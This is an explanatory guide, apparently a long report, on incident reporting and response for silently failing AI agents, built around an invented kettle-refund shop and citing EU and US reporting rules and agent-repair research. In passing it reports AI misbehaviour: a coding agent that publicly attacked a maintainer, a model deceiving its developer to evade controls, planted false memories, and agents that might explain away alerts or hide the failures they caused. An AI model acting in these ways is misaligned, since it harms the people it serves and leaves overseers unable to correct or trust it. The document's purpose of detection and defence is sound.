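| 2. Scope | Does the law exclude this field, such as military use? | None |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did someone copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model), or did the developer lose control? | Does the agent keep paying after someone has switched it off? |
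| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? | Do the bad refunds come from one price feed? |
| 5. Harm | What kind, and does it reach level 4 or 5 of 5? | How much money, and how many customers? |
| 6. Spread | Does containment need several countries? | Have other companies acted on the result? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Can the shop get the money back? |
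| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape expose a weakness elsewhere? | Did a clerk stop a $480 refund just in time? |

Five incidents were classified as "escalate": a state-backed espionage campaign that used Claude Code, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a set of Russian influence campaigns, and a network of propaganda sites aimed at chatbots' training data. Two were classified as "alert", which means sharing information. In one, researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

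The criteria excluded the remaining three: military targeting systems, OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, and an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI. As the ricin case shows, if the shop's first test is whether AI was the cause, it could drop a report before anyone has had time to find out.

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, and less well on harm that builds up. Grok's users produced about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak, but a single image might score only 2 or 3 for severity. Gomez and colleagues report that this case escalated once they assessed the images together, although neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of their quantified scale. The escalation therefore seems to have depended on the assessors'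 judgement as well as the written thresholds.

The researchers also designed the criteria, chose the incidents and decided which results were right, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. None of the ten incidents is a quiet business error like a wrong refund. The test is more useful for the weaknesses it exposed than as proof that the eight criteria work.

### Why triggers miss what they were written for

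Gomez and colleagues trace the weaknesses to three layers: data at the bottom, then definitions, then triggers. The data determine what anyone can detect, and the definitions set what counts as an incident and how to score it. The triggers depend on both. For example, if the shop doesn't store the price paid alongside each refund, nobody can count wrong amounts, so a limit on wrong amounts will never fire. Even with good data, if the shop defines a wrong refund as one above the price paid, a refund for an undamaged toaster won't count as wrong.

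They then describe four patterns that lead to under-detection in current AI laws.

Some rules require reporting only after harm has occurred. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, but the developer usually can't see what the thieves do after the theft. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

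Another is judging every incident alone. The 100 bad refunds would pass through such a system as 100 trivial overpayments.

Legal thresholds can also be impossible to test in practice. The European law counts breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. To apply it, a developer would have to list those obligations and work out what a breach of each looks like in its own data. California's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, are easy to test but exclude many harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

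The last pattern is treating a continuing condition as an event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such a condition has no start, end or single occurrence to report. A trigger based on whether harm is present would always be on, so people would ignore it, and switching it off would hide the problem. A refund agent that has always been wrong 1% of the time creates the same problem on a small scale.

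### Adding up failures with one cause

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires European financial firms to manage and report failures in their computer systems. According to Gomez and colleagues, its detailed rules make firms add together related incidents that share a root cause, rather than judge each one separately. Thresholds for the combined incidents include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in two or more member states, and a financial impact above €100,000.

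DORA doesn't apply to a kettle shop, but the shop's potential losses show why the rule exists. A $480 refund for a $48 kettle overpays by $432, which no threshold would catch. If all 100 bad refunds a day were that large, the shop would lose $43,200 daily, and its total losses would pass €100,000 in about three days.

Nobody knows the root cause when the first reports arrive, so the shop can group defects by what is visible, such as the product, tool, payment method, refund rule or agent version. It then has to allow for coincidence. If half of all customers pay with one brand of card, about half of any unrelated defects will involve that card. Three defects in a week on a lamp that sells five times a week are much more suspicious.

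### Setting a tolerance

For continuing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring against tolerances and requiring escalation when they are exceeded. Financial firms handle fraud this way, expecting some losses every month and escalating when losses exceed a set level. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. The useful signal is then an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm.

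The proposal has three steps, in order:

1. Agree on categories of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how chatbots may affect users' minds, but they measured different things, so nobody can add the figures together.
2. Measure continuously. The published figures are snapshots from research projects.
3. Set the limits, such as a spike above the usual level, a rise that lasts for a given period, or a fixed ceiling for one kind of harm.

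Gomez and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that no AI framework yet includes this principle. Japan's AI Safety Institute defines an incident by reference to a tolerance, though it doesn't describe how to monitor changes. Gomez and colleagues also concede that there are too few recorded AI incidents worldwide to establish what is normal. A shop with 10,000 refunds a day doesn't have that problem, so the idea may work better inside a company than between countries.

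Suppose the hourly ledger comparison normally finds 20 wrong refunds a day. The shop could set two limits:

- **A ceiling of 50 a day**, or 0.5% of refunds. The head of refunds chooses it according to what the shop can afford.
- **A rise to 35 or more in a day.** If errors are independent and the average stays at 20, chance alone would produce this about once in two years. If a fault doubles the average to 40, the alarm has roughly an 80% chance of going off on the first day, even though the count is still under the ceiling.

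The ceiling is meant to catch an agent that was wrong from its first day and so would never set off the alarm for rising errors. The shop should also watch how errors are distributed, since 20 errors a day that suddenly all involve one payment method would stay within both limits.

Errors under the ceiling are still unacceptable, so staff correct each of the 49 wrong refunds on a day when the total stays below it. For some failures, such as sending one customer's address to another, the ceiling should be zero. Nobody should raise a ceiling during an incident, when the temptation to do so is greatest.

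These limits apply to errors that the ledger comparison can find. Misread requests need a separate limit based on the random sample. That limit takes longer to cross because reviewers read few runs.

### A severity table for the refund agent

Once a trigger fires, the person on call has to judge how bad the problem could be. With a crash, the number of affected customers is soon clear. With a silent failure, the confirmed cases may be a small part of the total, so the shop should estimate the rest:

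possible number affected = failures per day × days since the last check that would have caught them

Suppose a clerk checks 300 refunds and finds three of $480 for $48 kettles. The confirmed loss is $1,296. At that rate, there would be about 100 bad refunds a day, and nobody had compared refunds with prices for nine days, so the failure could have produced 900 bad refunds and a loss of $388,800. If the hourly comparison had been running, the estimate would be about four bad refunds and $1,800.

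The limits below are invented, and another business would choose its own.

| Level | Possible harm | Can the shop undo it? | Customers possibly affected | Possible silence time | Who must know | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Defect | Under $500 | Yes, or it can write off the loss | 1 | Under a day, or a search finds no repeat | Lead engineer, through the defect log | Next working day |
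| 2. Incident | $500 to $5,000 | Only with customers' help | 2 to 49 | 1 to 7 days | Person on call | 2 hours |
| 3. Serious | $5,000 to $500,000, or any leak of personal data | Not completely | 50 to 2,999 | 8 to 30 days | Head of refunds and finance duty manager, plus the shop's lawyer for a data leak | 1 hour |
| 4. Critical | Over $500,000, or danger to a person | No, and the damage is severe | 3,000 or more | Over 30 days | Chief executive and the shop's lawyer | 30 minutes |

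An incident is assigned the highest level it reaches in any column, so the kettle refunds are a level 3. A breach of the daily ceiling is a level 3 whatever the amounts. The deadlines run from the first suspicion. If the recipient doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the caller tries the deputy and then the next level up.

The person on call has one hour and doesn't know the extent of the incident, and the time to detection is often the best clue to it. Gomez and colleagues considered the time to detection as a criterion but left it out because it describes the monitoring rather than the incident. That is reasonable for an authority comparing incidents whose extent is known.

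They also found that their scale couldn't combine different kinds of harm, so an incident could score 3 in several categories and never reach 4. The shop could raise the level by one when a failure causes more than one kind of harm, such as when customers lose money and also receive threatening letters about debts they don't owe. It shouldn't raise the level merely because the money, the number of customers and the silence time are all high, since those three rise together.

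The level can also come down. If a search of the ledger shows that the three kettles were the only cases, the incident drops to level 2. The person who lowers the level writes down the evidence, and should not be someone who built the part under suspicion.

### Suspicion without proof

Silent failures rarely arrive with proof. A written rule can prevent a wait like the three weeks that Anthropic took to act on users' complaints:

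- Anyone may report a suspicion by phone, without knowing the cause and without having ruled out a mistake of their own.
- The person on call assigns the level the problem would have if the suspicion were true.
- That person has 30 minutes to find evidence against it, such as a sale in the ledger that matches the payment.
- If the 30 minutes pass without such evidence, the shop treats the incident as real.

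Most suspicions will be wrong, but an engineer can check each one in about half an hour. Even if only one in 100 were real, finding it would take 50 hours of an engineer's time. The kettle fault costs the shop $43,200 for every day it continues.

The rule works only if people use it, and a clerk who gets blamed for a false alarm won't call again. Gomez and colleagues mention that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and the shop could promise the same. It should also log near misses, because the price feed is still wrong even after a clerk stops a $480 refund from going out.

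### Alerts that take another route

An alert is no use if it has to pass through the system that has failed. Wu's personal assistant sent only empty messages for 13 hours, and an alert sent through the same chat during that time would presumably have been empty too.

For the refund shop, this suggests running the program that compares refunds with the ledger on a different server from the agent, under its own account, and having it alert people by phone call or text message. The agent should have no part in writing, summarising or forwarding the alert, because it might leave out the important line or explain it away. The alert should contain the original figures ("Order 8841: paid $480, price $48") so that whoever receives it doesn't need to open the agent's dashboard.

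A broken checker sends no alerts, just like a working one on a day with nothing to report. The program should therefore send a short message every morning, such as "10,000 refunds compared, 18 mismatches", and a separate timer should call the person on duty if the message doesn't come. Once a month, someone can put a deliberately wrong entry in a test copy of the ledger to check whether it triggers a phone call.

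### Whether agents should respond first

Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea that agents should take over on-call work, argues that they can already do most of it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, quotes and then criticises his proposal, in which software would investigate its own alerts, fix what it can, and call a person only for "something genuinely novel". Tane doesn't expect most teams to do this, but thinks they should.

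The team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has tried part of it. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2.33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from one of the models Kiro serves were stalling midway. An agent searched logs and records across several systems, ruled out competing explanations and posted a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with each claim linked to the query behind it. The engineer on call read the diagnosis and decided what to do.

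Agents suit this work because it is mostly reading. The Kiro agent only fetches information in 96.9% of its tool calls. In another case, the agent matched every error to its routing record, which an engineer was unlikely to attempt at a weekend, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two sections of the service. For ambiguous questions, the system queries models from three companies and gathers more evidence if their answers differ. A shared tracker stops ten agents from each reporting the same fault.

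This is a vendor writing about its own product, and a few successful investigations can't establish how often the diagnoses are wrong. Somarouthu does admit that the part of the system that stores corrections for later use once accepted whatever text was pending. Every later session receives these corrections, so a wrong one could mislead many investigations.

Hochstein accepts that agents will often succeed, but he worries about incidents they can't handle but try to fix anyway. The person who then gets involved faces a fault that was too hard for the agents and that their repairs have made worse. The agents may still be making changes while the person tries to understand what happened. Hochstein argues that complex automation can handle more situations than simple automation but is harder to reason about when it fails. He cites the crash of Air France flight 447, the Boeing 737 MAX accidents,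 and the unexpected methods that OpenAI's agents used in the attack on Hugging Face.

So far this is a prediction, and Hochstein doesn't cite an outage that responding agents made worse. At the refund shop, for example, an agent could find 900 apparent overpayments and charge each customer's card $432, including some customers who had returned ten kettles and were owed the full $480.

The Kiro team's experience doesn't really answer him, because its agent had read-only access to the company's cloud accounts and a person made the decision. The dispute is mainly about letting agents make repairs and decide when to wake someone. The second permission is a particular problem for silent failures, because an agent's decision not to call anyone can also be wrong without raising an error. An agent investigating the kettle refunds, for example, might find that every payment matched the order tool's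 output and close the case, even though the order tool caused the fault.

The Kiro agent also starts work when an alarm fires, but no alarm fires for the refund agent. The shop could instead send each mismatch from the ledger comparison to a responding agent with read-only access to the ledger and the run records. That agent could collect similar cases and propose a severity level. It should be able to raise the level but not lower it or close the incident, and the person on call should receive the alert at the same time as the agent.

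### Two delays before an authority hears

Escalation inside a company and notice to outside parties follow separate timelines. In the Medicare portal case, which involved OpenAI and the Australian government, the portal was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the government on 10 September. Discovery therefore took between 44 and 74 days, and notification took another 10 to 40, depending on the day in August when OpenAI discovered the access.

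Better detection would have shortened the first delay, the weeks when nobody knew about the incident. A stricter reporting rule could have shortened only the second. Under a rule that allowed 15 days from discovery, for example, a report on 10 September would have been late if OpenAI had found out before 26 August. Most of the new AI laws have this limitation, because their deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident.

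### The European reporting duty and its dates

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

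The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. In some cases the period starts when the organisation using the system becomes aware. The limit is ten days for a death, where suspicion of a causal link is enough, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must also tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later analysis of the causes.

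If a failure went unnoticed for 60 days, a report on day 75 could still be on time. Article 73 does not limit how long a failure can go unnoticed, though the Act separately requires providers to monitor their systems after release.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left that date unchanged but postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reporting duty is therefore formally in force before the classification rules it depends on. On a plain reading, few providers, if any, have to report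 under it yet, but the regulation doesn't state this explicitly.

Systems already in service on the later dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. For an agent whose model and instructions change every few weeks, it is unclear which change would end the exemption. The European Union also changed the rules so that reports usually go to its AI Office instead of a national authority when the same company or group makes both the model and the system built on it.

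Official guidance might settle some of these questions. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance in September 2025, after the legal deadline for the guidance had passed (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The final version had still not been published when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress in 2026.

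A refund agent probably falls outside these reporting rules. The shop may well be a provider, but paying refunds isn't among the high-risk uses that the National Law Review lists, and a $432 overpayment isn't serious harm to property. An agent that silently mis-scored loan applications could fall within the rules, because even small errors could breach fundamental rights if they fell mainly on one ethnic group.

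### Rules for the companies that make the models

The other new duties apply to developers of the most powerful models. Signatories of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Its incident rules cover models with *systemic risk*, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The National Law Review notes that the Omnibus didn't delay these duties, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission published a reporting template for them in November 2025.

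California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which are the largest and most capable AI models. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Would a silent refund error count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Awareness of a serious incident; 2 to 15 days | No, unless the use is high-risk and the harm serious |
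| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Awareness that the model was involved; 2 to 15 days | No |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovery of a critical safety incident; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Determining that an incident has occurred; 72 hours | No |

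Gomez and colleagues single out one exception to SB 53's focus on confirmed harm. A model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls can be reportable before anyone is hurt. A refund agent that falsely writes "your refund has been processed" wouldn't qualify, because it is misleading a customer, not its developer.

Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be compulsory because the developer is usually the only one who can see the early signs and has the least reason to publicise them, while the people who could judge the harm never learn its cause. A shop is in a similar position towards its customers, but it has no comparable duty to tell a regulator about wrong refunds.

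The shop may still owe the customers something. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Iyer includes among the public failures, an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline liable. Contracts with the payment company or an insurer may set notice periods, and data protection law can apply if the agent reveals personal details. The shop's lawyer should list these deadlines before an incident, next to the names in the severity table, because some may pass before anyone finds the cause.

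## Stopping the agent and repairing what it did

Once the person on call treats a suspicion as real, the shop has six things to do:

1. Save the run records, the agent's memory and the current versions of its model, instructions and tools.
2. Limit or stop the agent.
3. Find the runs that the failure affected.
4. Correct them, in the ledger and in every other system they reached.
5. Tell the people affected.
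6. Restart the agent under close watch.

Saving the evidence comes first because later steps can destroy it. CoSAI recommends making copies before containment, and one of its containment measures is resetting the agent's memory. Making the copies needn't delay stopping the agent, though. Withdrawing the payment tool destroys no evidence, so the person on call can do that immediately, then make the copies before anyone restarts a server, clears the memory or installs a fix.

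### Ways to contain the agent

*AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for judging how mature an agent is, counts an emergency stop only if it halts work already under way. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, this can mean revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queues and shutting down the environments where the agent runs. The refund agent has only two or three runs in progress at any moment, but waiting payments would still go out if the stop doesn't freeze the payment queue.

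A full stop is one of several options. The speeds below are estimates for the invented shop.

| Measure | Speed | Business cost | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Minutes | About 417 requests an hour wait, and customers get no answer | Only payments that the payment company has already accepted |
| Read-only mode | Minutes, if the shop has set it up | Staff must enter every decision by hand | Lookups, and draft decisions that may be wrong |
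| Removal of the payment tool | Under a minute | Refunds wait, but the agent still collects claims | Messages to customers and changes to other records |
| Human approval for one class of refund | Minutes, if an approval queue exists | Three minutes of staff time per refund | All other refunds, with whatever errors they contain |
| Return to an earlier version | Minutes to hours | Small, if the old version works | Everything, including faults outside the agent |

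For the $480 kettle refunds, removing the payment tool is the best first step. It stops the loss quickly, and the shop can restore the tool just as quickly if the suspicion is wrong. It would be a poor first step if the agent were sending customers' addresses to strangers, because the messages would continue.

The shop can also keep a tool but restrict what it accepts, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) calls *tool fencing*. A payment tool that rejects any refund above the price in the sales ledger would contain the kettle fault and let the other refunds through. But the shop has to identify the fault before it can choose the right restriction.

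Human approval works best when it covers only a small class of actions. If 2% of an agent's 10,000 daily refunds exceed $400, approving those takes staff about ten hours a day, while approving all of them would take 500. Wrong refunds below $400 would still go out. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer systems, ties each approval to one exact call and makes it expire, so an agent can't use approval for a $48 payment to send $480.

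Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if a change to the agent caused the failure. It wouldn't repair a faulty order tool, for example. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that a rollback needs a known safe state to return to, which an agent that has been wrong since its first day doesn't have.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts by limiting how often the agent can call its tools and ends with a permanent shutdown. Limiting tool calls suits an agent stuck in a loop, but with the refund agent, halving the number of requests would still leave 50 bad refunds a day.

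Whichever measures the shop prepares, it should time them in advance. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI calls for teams to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint.

### When stopping does harm

Pausing refunds for a day saves the $43,200 that the kettle fault costs but delays 9,900 good refunds. The pause is worthwhile if the delay costs less than about $4.36 per good refund, as it probably does for most shops.

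If a pharmacy's agent renews prescriptions, stopping it completely might leave patients without medicine, while letting it continue might send some of them the wrong dose. The pharmacy could instead let the agent process renewals that exactly match the last prescription and send the rest to a pharmacist. A reduced mode like this makes sense when staff can't take over all the work and a simple check separates the safe cases from the doubtful ones.

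AWS recommends rehearsed runbooks, but staff following them couldn't handle all 10,000 refund requests a day, so the runbooks should list which requests to handle first.

A reduced mode can become a silent failure. When a component of Wu's assistant lost its filter for five days, it logged the change, but nobody read the entry. The shop should give any reduced mode an owner and an end time, and remind both of the agent's owners every day that it is still on.

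### AIR and repair within a single run

In the steps so far, people respond after a run has ended. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built a system that makes the agent respond to an incident during the run. Developers write rules in advance, each with three parts. A rule for the refund agent might look like this:

- **Trigger:** the agent has called the payment tool.
- **Check:** the payment is higher than the price in the sales ledger.
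- **Remedy:** block further payments on this order, record the overpayment and alert the person on call.

After every tool call, AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches that tool. The agent then inspects the current state of its environment and decides whether a rule's check describes what has happened. If it does, the agent carries out that rule's remedy with its own tools and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in later runs.

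The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent and judged the outcomes by hand. The table includes only tasks in which the agent caused an incident.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 in repairable categories |
| Handles objects in a simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) |

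The perfect repair score for code agents covers only 7 of the 25 categories. In the other 18, which include deleting sensitive files and posting them online, the researchers marked repair as not applicable because the effects were irreversible.

When the agents had no written remedies and had to work out their own repairs, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the home and from 98% to 77% in the browser. The rules that AIR wrote for later runs cut incidents among 100 coding tasks from 54 to 6 in the second round and to none in the third. But each round repeated the same tasks, so this is little evidence about new kinds of failure.

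AIR can act on a failure that raises no error because it also checks after successful calls. In one example, the simulated robot pours coffee onto a television that is switched on. The pour succeeds, but AIR detects the hazard and has the robot turn off the television and then clean up the spill. With the rule above, AIR could detect a $480 refund within seconds if the agent can read the sales ledger.

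This approach has three weaknesses when failures are silent. First, someone must foresee a failure to write a rule for it, and the researchers wrote their rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. Second, only a tool call can trigger a rule, so a payment rule would never run if the agent claimed to have paid without calling the payment tool. Third, the same model does the work and checks it, so an agent that mistook the kettle for the toaster could repeat the mistake when checking.

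The checks also made harmless tasks 40–44% slower, which would turn a 20-second refund run into one of about 28 seconds. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, but that sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate that would interrupt hundreds of refunds a day at the shop. AIR seems most useful for a few serious errors that code can't check for, and it can't find the bad refunds that went out before anyone wrote the rule.

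### Finding the affected runs

The best place to start is the system of record. The shop can run its hourly ledger comparison over all stored records and use the earliest mismatch as a first estimate of when the failure began. The comparison finds wrong amounts and missing payments, but not refunds for the wrong item.

The next step is to look for something that nearly all the bad runs share and few good ones do, such as a tool version or a product. In post-mortems, Wu asks why the failure happened now and not before, because it may have required several conditions that are harmless on their own. Suppose the order tool drops decimal points. This does no harm while a kettle's price is listed as 48, but once the list's format changes, the tool turns 48.0 into 480. Dating the failure from the tool's release would then put its start months too early, and searching only for kettle orders would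 miss a coffee machine priced at 68.6.

When only a person can recognise the failure, reviewers can find when it began by repeatedly halving the range of possible dates. Suppose the agent began to misread claims for several items in the last 60 days, and now gets 20% of them wrong. Reviewers read 14 such claims from day 30, which gives them a 95% chance of finding a bad one if the failure had already begun. If they find one, they go back to day 15; otherwise they go forward to day 45. Six rounds narrow 60 days to one and take about four hours. If the shop didn't know which claims were at risk, reviewers would have to read 300 claims in each round, and the search would take 90 hours. The method works only if the failure began once and then continued, so reviewers should also read some claims from before and after the date they find.

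Running the old requests again is less reliable because a model may answer the same prompt differently, and the tools may read data that has since changed (Chawla and Koul, 2026). *Chronicle* presents software that records the inputs and outputs of each model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can replay a run from the record while one chosen part runs live with new code.

Chawla and Koul built this replay to test repairs, but the shop could also use it to find affected runs. It would send the recorded order lookups through the repaired order tool and list every run in which the price comes back different. The tool would have to read prices as they stood on the original day, and any live payment call should go to a test system so that the replay doesn't pay customers again. Chawla and Koul's evidence comes from six small incidents with a simulated model, including one in which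 the refund amount came from the order number.

Replay also depends on complete logs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes test software that replaced the tool outputs in some logs with empty lists, which made those logs useless for checking what evidence a decision was based on.

A search may return nothing because it failed. Wu's diagnostic programs now record "access denied" separately from an empty result. The shop can test every search by checking that it returns the three kettle refunds the shop already knows about.

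### Working out the exposure

Until the search is complete, the shop can work from the estimate behind the severity level, extended to cover the time until the agent stops:

exposure = bad runs per day × (days of silence + days until containment)

The table assumes immediate containment and 100 bad refunds a day, each of which overpays by $432 and takes staff 20 minutes to correct. The first and last rows use the shortest and longest times that Wu reports for a failure going undetected.

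| Silence | Runs to search | Bad refunds | Overpaid | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 hours | 5,417 | 54 | About $23,000 | 18 hours |
| 9 days | 90,000 | 900 | $388,800 | 300 hours |
| 60 days | 600,000 | 6,000 | $2.6 million | 2,000 hours |

In the first row, 13 hours is 13/24 of a day, and 100 × 13/24 is about 54.

The daily rate is usually the least certain number in this calculation. If it comes from 3 bad refunds in a sample of 300, the total for the 60 days the failure went unnoticed could be anywhere from 1,200 to 17,400. The rate may also have changed during that time. If it rose steadily from zero to 100 a day, the total would be 3,000. The shop should use the estimate to plan staffing, but correct accounts only from the list of runs it has found.

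### What the shop can reverse

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are. The right-hand column applies the classes to the refund shop.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | The agent looks up an order |
| R1 | The shop can restore the earlier state exactly | The agent enters a wrong return code, and nobody has used it yet |
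| R2 | A further action makes up for it at a limited, known cost | The agent pays $38 for a $48 kettle, and the shop sends the other $10 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | The agent pays $480, and the customer has to send $432 back |
| R4 | Nobody can undo it | The agent sends one customer's address to another |

The shop can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state, it can write the state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the wrong version. A payment to a customer's card does not meet the last two conditions.

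Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 (57%) in R4. These labels are drafts, and when one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI help, only 75 of his ratings matched them. Their experiments on undoing changes are more informative. When someone else had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in all eight trials. A more careful method merged the two versions when the edits were in different paragraphs and left the file alone when the edits overlapped.

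Restoring the shop's ledger from the copy made nine days ago would remove about 89,100 good refunds along with the 900 bad ones, and it wouldn't bring back any money. The shop should correct individual entries instead, and change a value back only if it is still the one the agent wrote. In the database trials, this rule preserved later changes to the same entry.

For most refunds the shop can only *compensate*, by taking a new action that makes up for the old one. The standard database method for this is the *saga*, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. Each step in a long task has a matching step that offsets it, and if the task fails, the system runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. If the agent recorded a kettle as broken, paid the refund and billed the supplier, the shop would cancel the supplier's bill, then settle the difference with the customer,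 then correct the return code.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on long-running agents offered any way to roll back. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that responders can, for example, trace a wrong price to the payments it caused.

The shop should choose compensating actions before an incident. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a language model asked to pick one can invent the action or its details. A correction can itself be wrong, so *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate permission for it. Staff could correct 20 cases and compare them with the ledger before processing the rest.

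### Wrong data in other systems and in the agent's memory

A bad refund can leave wrong data in places the refunds team never checks. SC Media advises listing everything the agent changed directly, then following each change through the automated processes it set off. For the shop, this means checking supplier bills, stock counts, sales reports and the bookkeeper's tax figures.

Some agents also keep notes from one run to the next, and a note such as "kettle refunds are $480" would remain after the order tool is repaired. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in the memory of agents and found 80% of them still there at the end of the conversation. The agents quoted the bad record in 97% of their wrong answers. The planted values raised the failure rate by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer. That is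 a good reason to make the refund agent look up the price and the rules every time.

Deleting the bad note from the agent's memory may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can draw a faulty rule from one run, act on it in later runs, and then write it into memory again as a new rule.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that traces what each bad memory record influenced, keeps whatever has independent support, and reruns only the steps that the final answer needs. The method produced a correct answer in 85% of 150 constructed cases, compared with 77% when a language model directed the repair. Wiping the whole memory worked in 41%, because it also removed records the agent needed.

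However, 27% of the repaired failures came back when the researchers asked the same question again, and with out-of-date records, 78% did. Rerunning almost every step cut the 27% rate to 7% but took 24 model calls per case instead of about 6. The method also needs a list of the bad records, which a team may not have during an incident.

For the refund agent, wiping the memory is probably the better choice, despite the 41%. The orders, prices and rules are all stored elsewhere, so the agent loses little that it can't look up again. The shop should keep a copy of the memory for the investigation.

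### Telling customers and restarting

The shop should write first to customers who received too little or nothing, because they are out of pocket and may not know why. The message should give the right amount, the date it will arrive and a person to contact. Staff should check each overpayment before asking for money back, and the head of refunds may decide that recovering small sums isn't worth the ill will. Suppliers and other teams that used the wrong data need a list of the affected entries. A person should approve all these messages, since the agent has already told customers something false.

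CoSAI recommends a gradual restart with extra monitoring and approval at each main stage. The backlog is a particular risk. If the shop withdrew the payment tool at 4.15 p.m. on Friday and restored it at 9 a.m. on Monday, about 27,000 requests would be waiting. An agent that still got 1% of them wrong could make 270 bad refunds as quickly as it cleared the queue.

The shop could restart in three steps:

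1. Staff approve the first 300 payments, chosen to include many claims of the kind that failed. This takes about 15 hours of staff time.
2. The agent handles new requests alone, while the backlog goes through in batches of 1,000. The ledger comparison runs after each batch.
3. Normal service resumes once the backlog is clear and the comparison has found nothing unusual for a week.

During the first two steps, the limits should be much tighter than usual. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a *circuit breaker* that stops an agent after repeated failed repairs and hands the problem to a person. The shop could use a circuit breaker that withdraws the payment tool after the first refund above the ledger price, rather than after the 50 errors that normally breach the daily ceiling.

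## Investigating the failure and testing the checks

Once the refund agent is running again, the shop still has to explain the $480 refunds. The model was partly at fault, since it might have detected that $480 is a lot for a kettle. But a different model would have received the same price from the same authorised tool, so replacing the model might not fix anything. Blaming the model also doesn't explain why the error spread to so many refunds or why nobody noticed for nine days.

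### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu's post-mortems on the personal assistant divide each cause into three layers. The *trigger* is the outside event that starts the failure, the *amplifier* is the design flaw that spreads it, and the *concealer* is whatever keeps people from noticing. For the kettle refunds, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The price list changed its format from 48 to 48.0 | Restore the old format |
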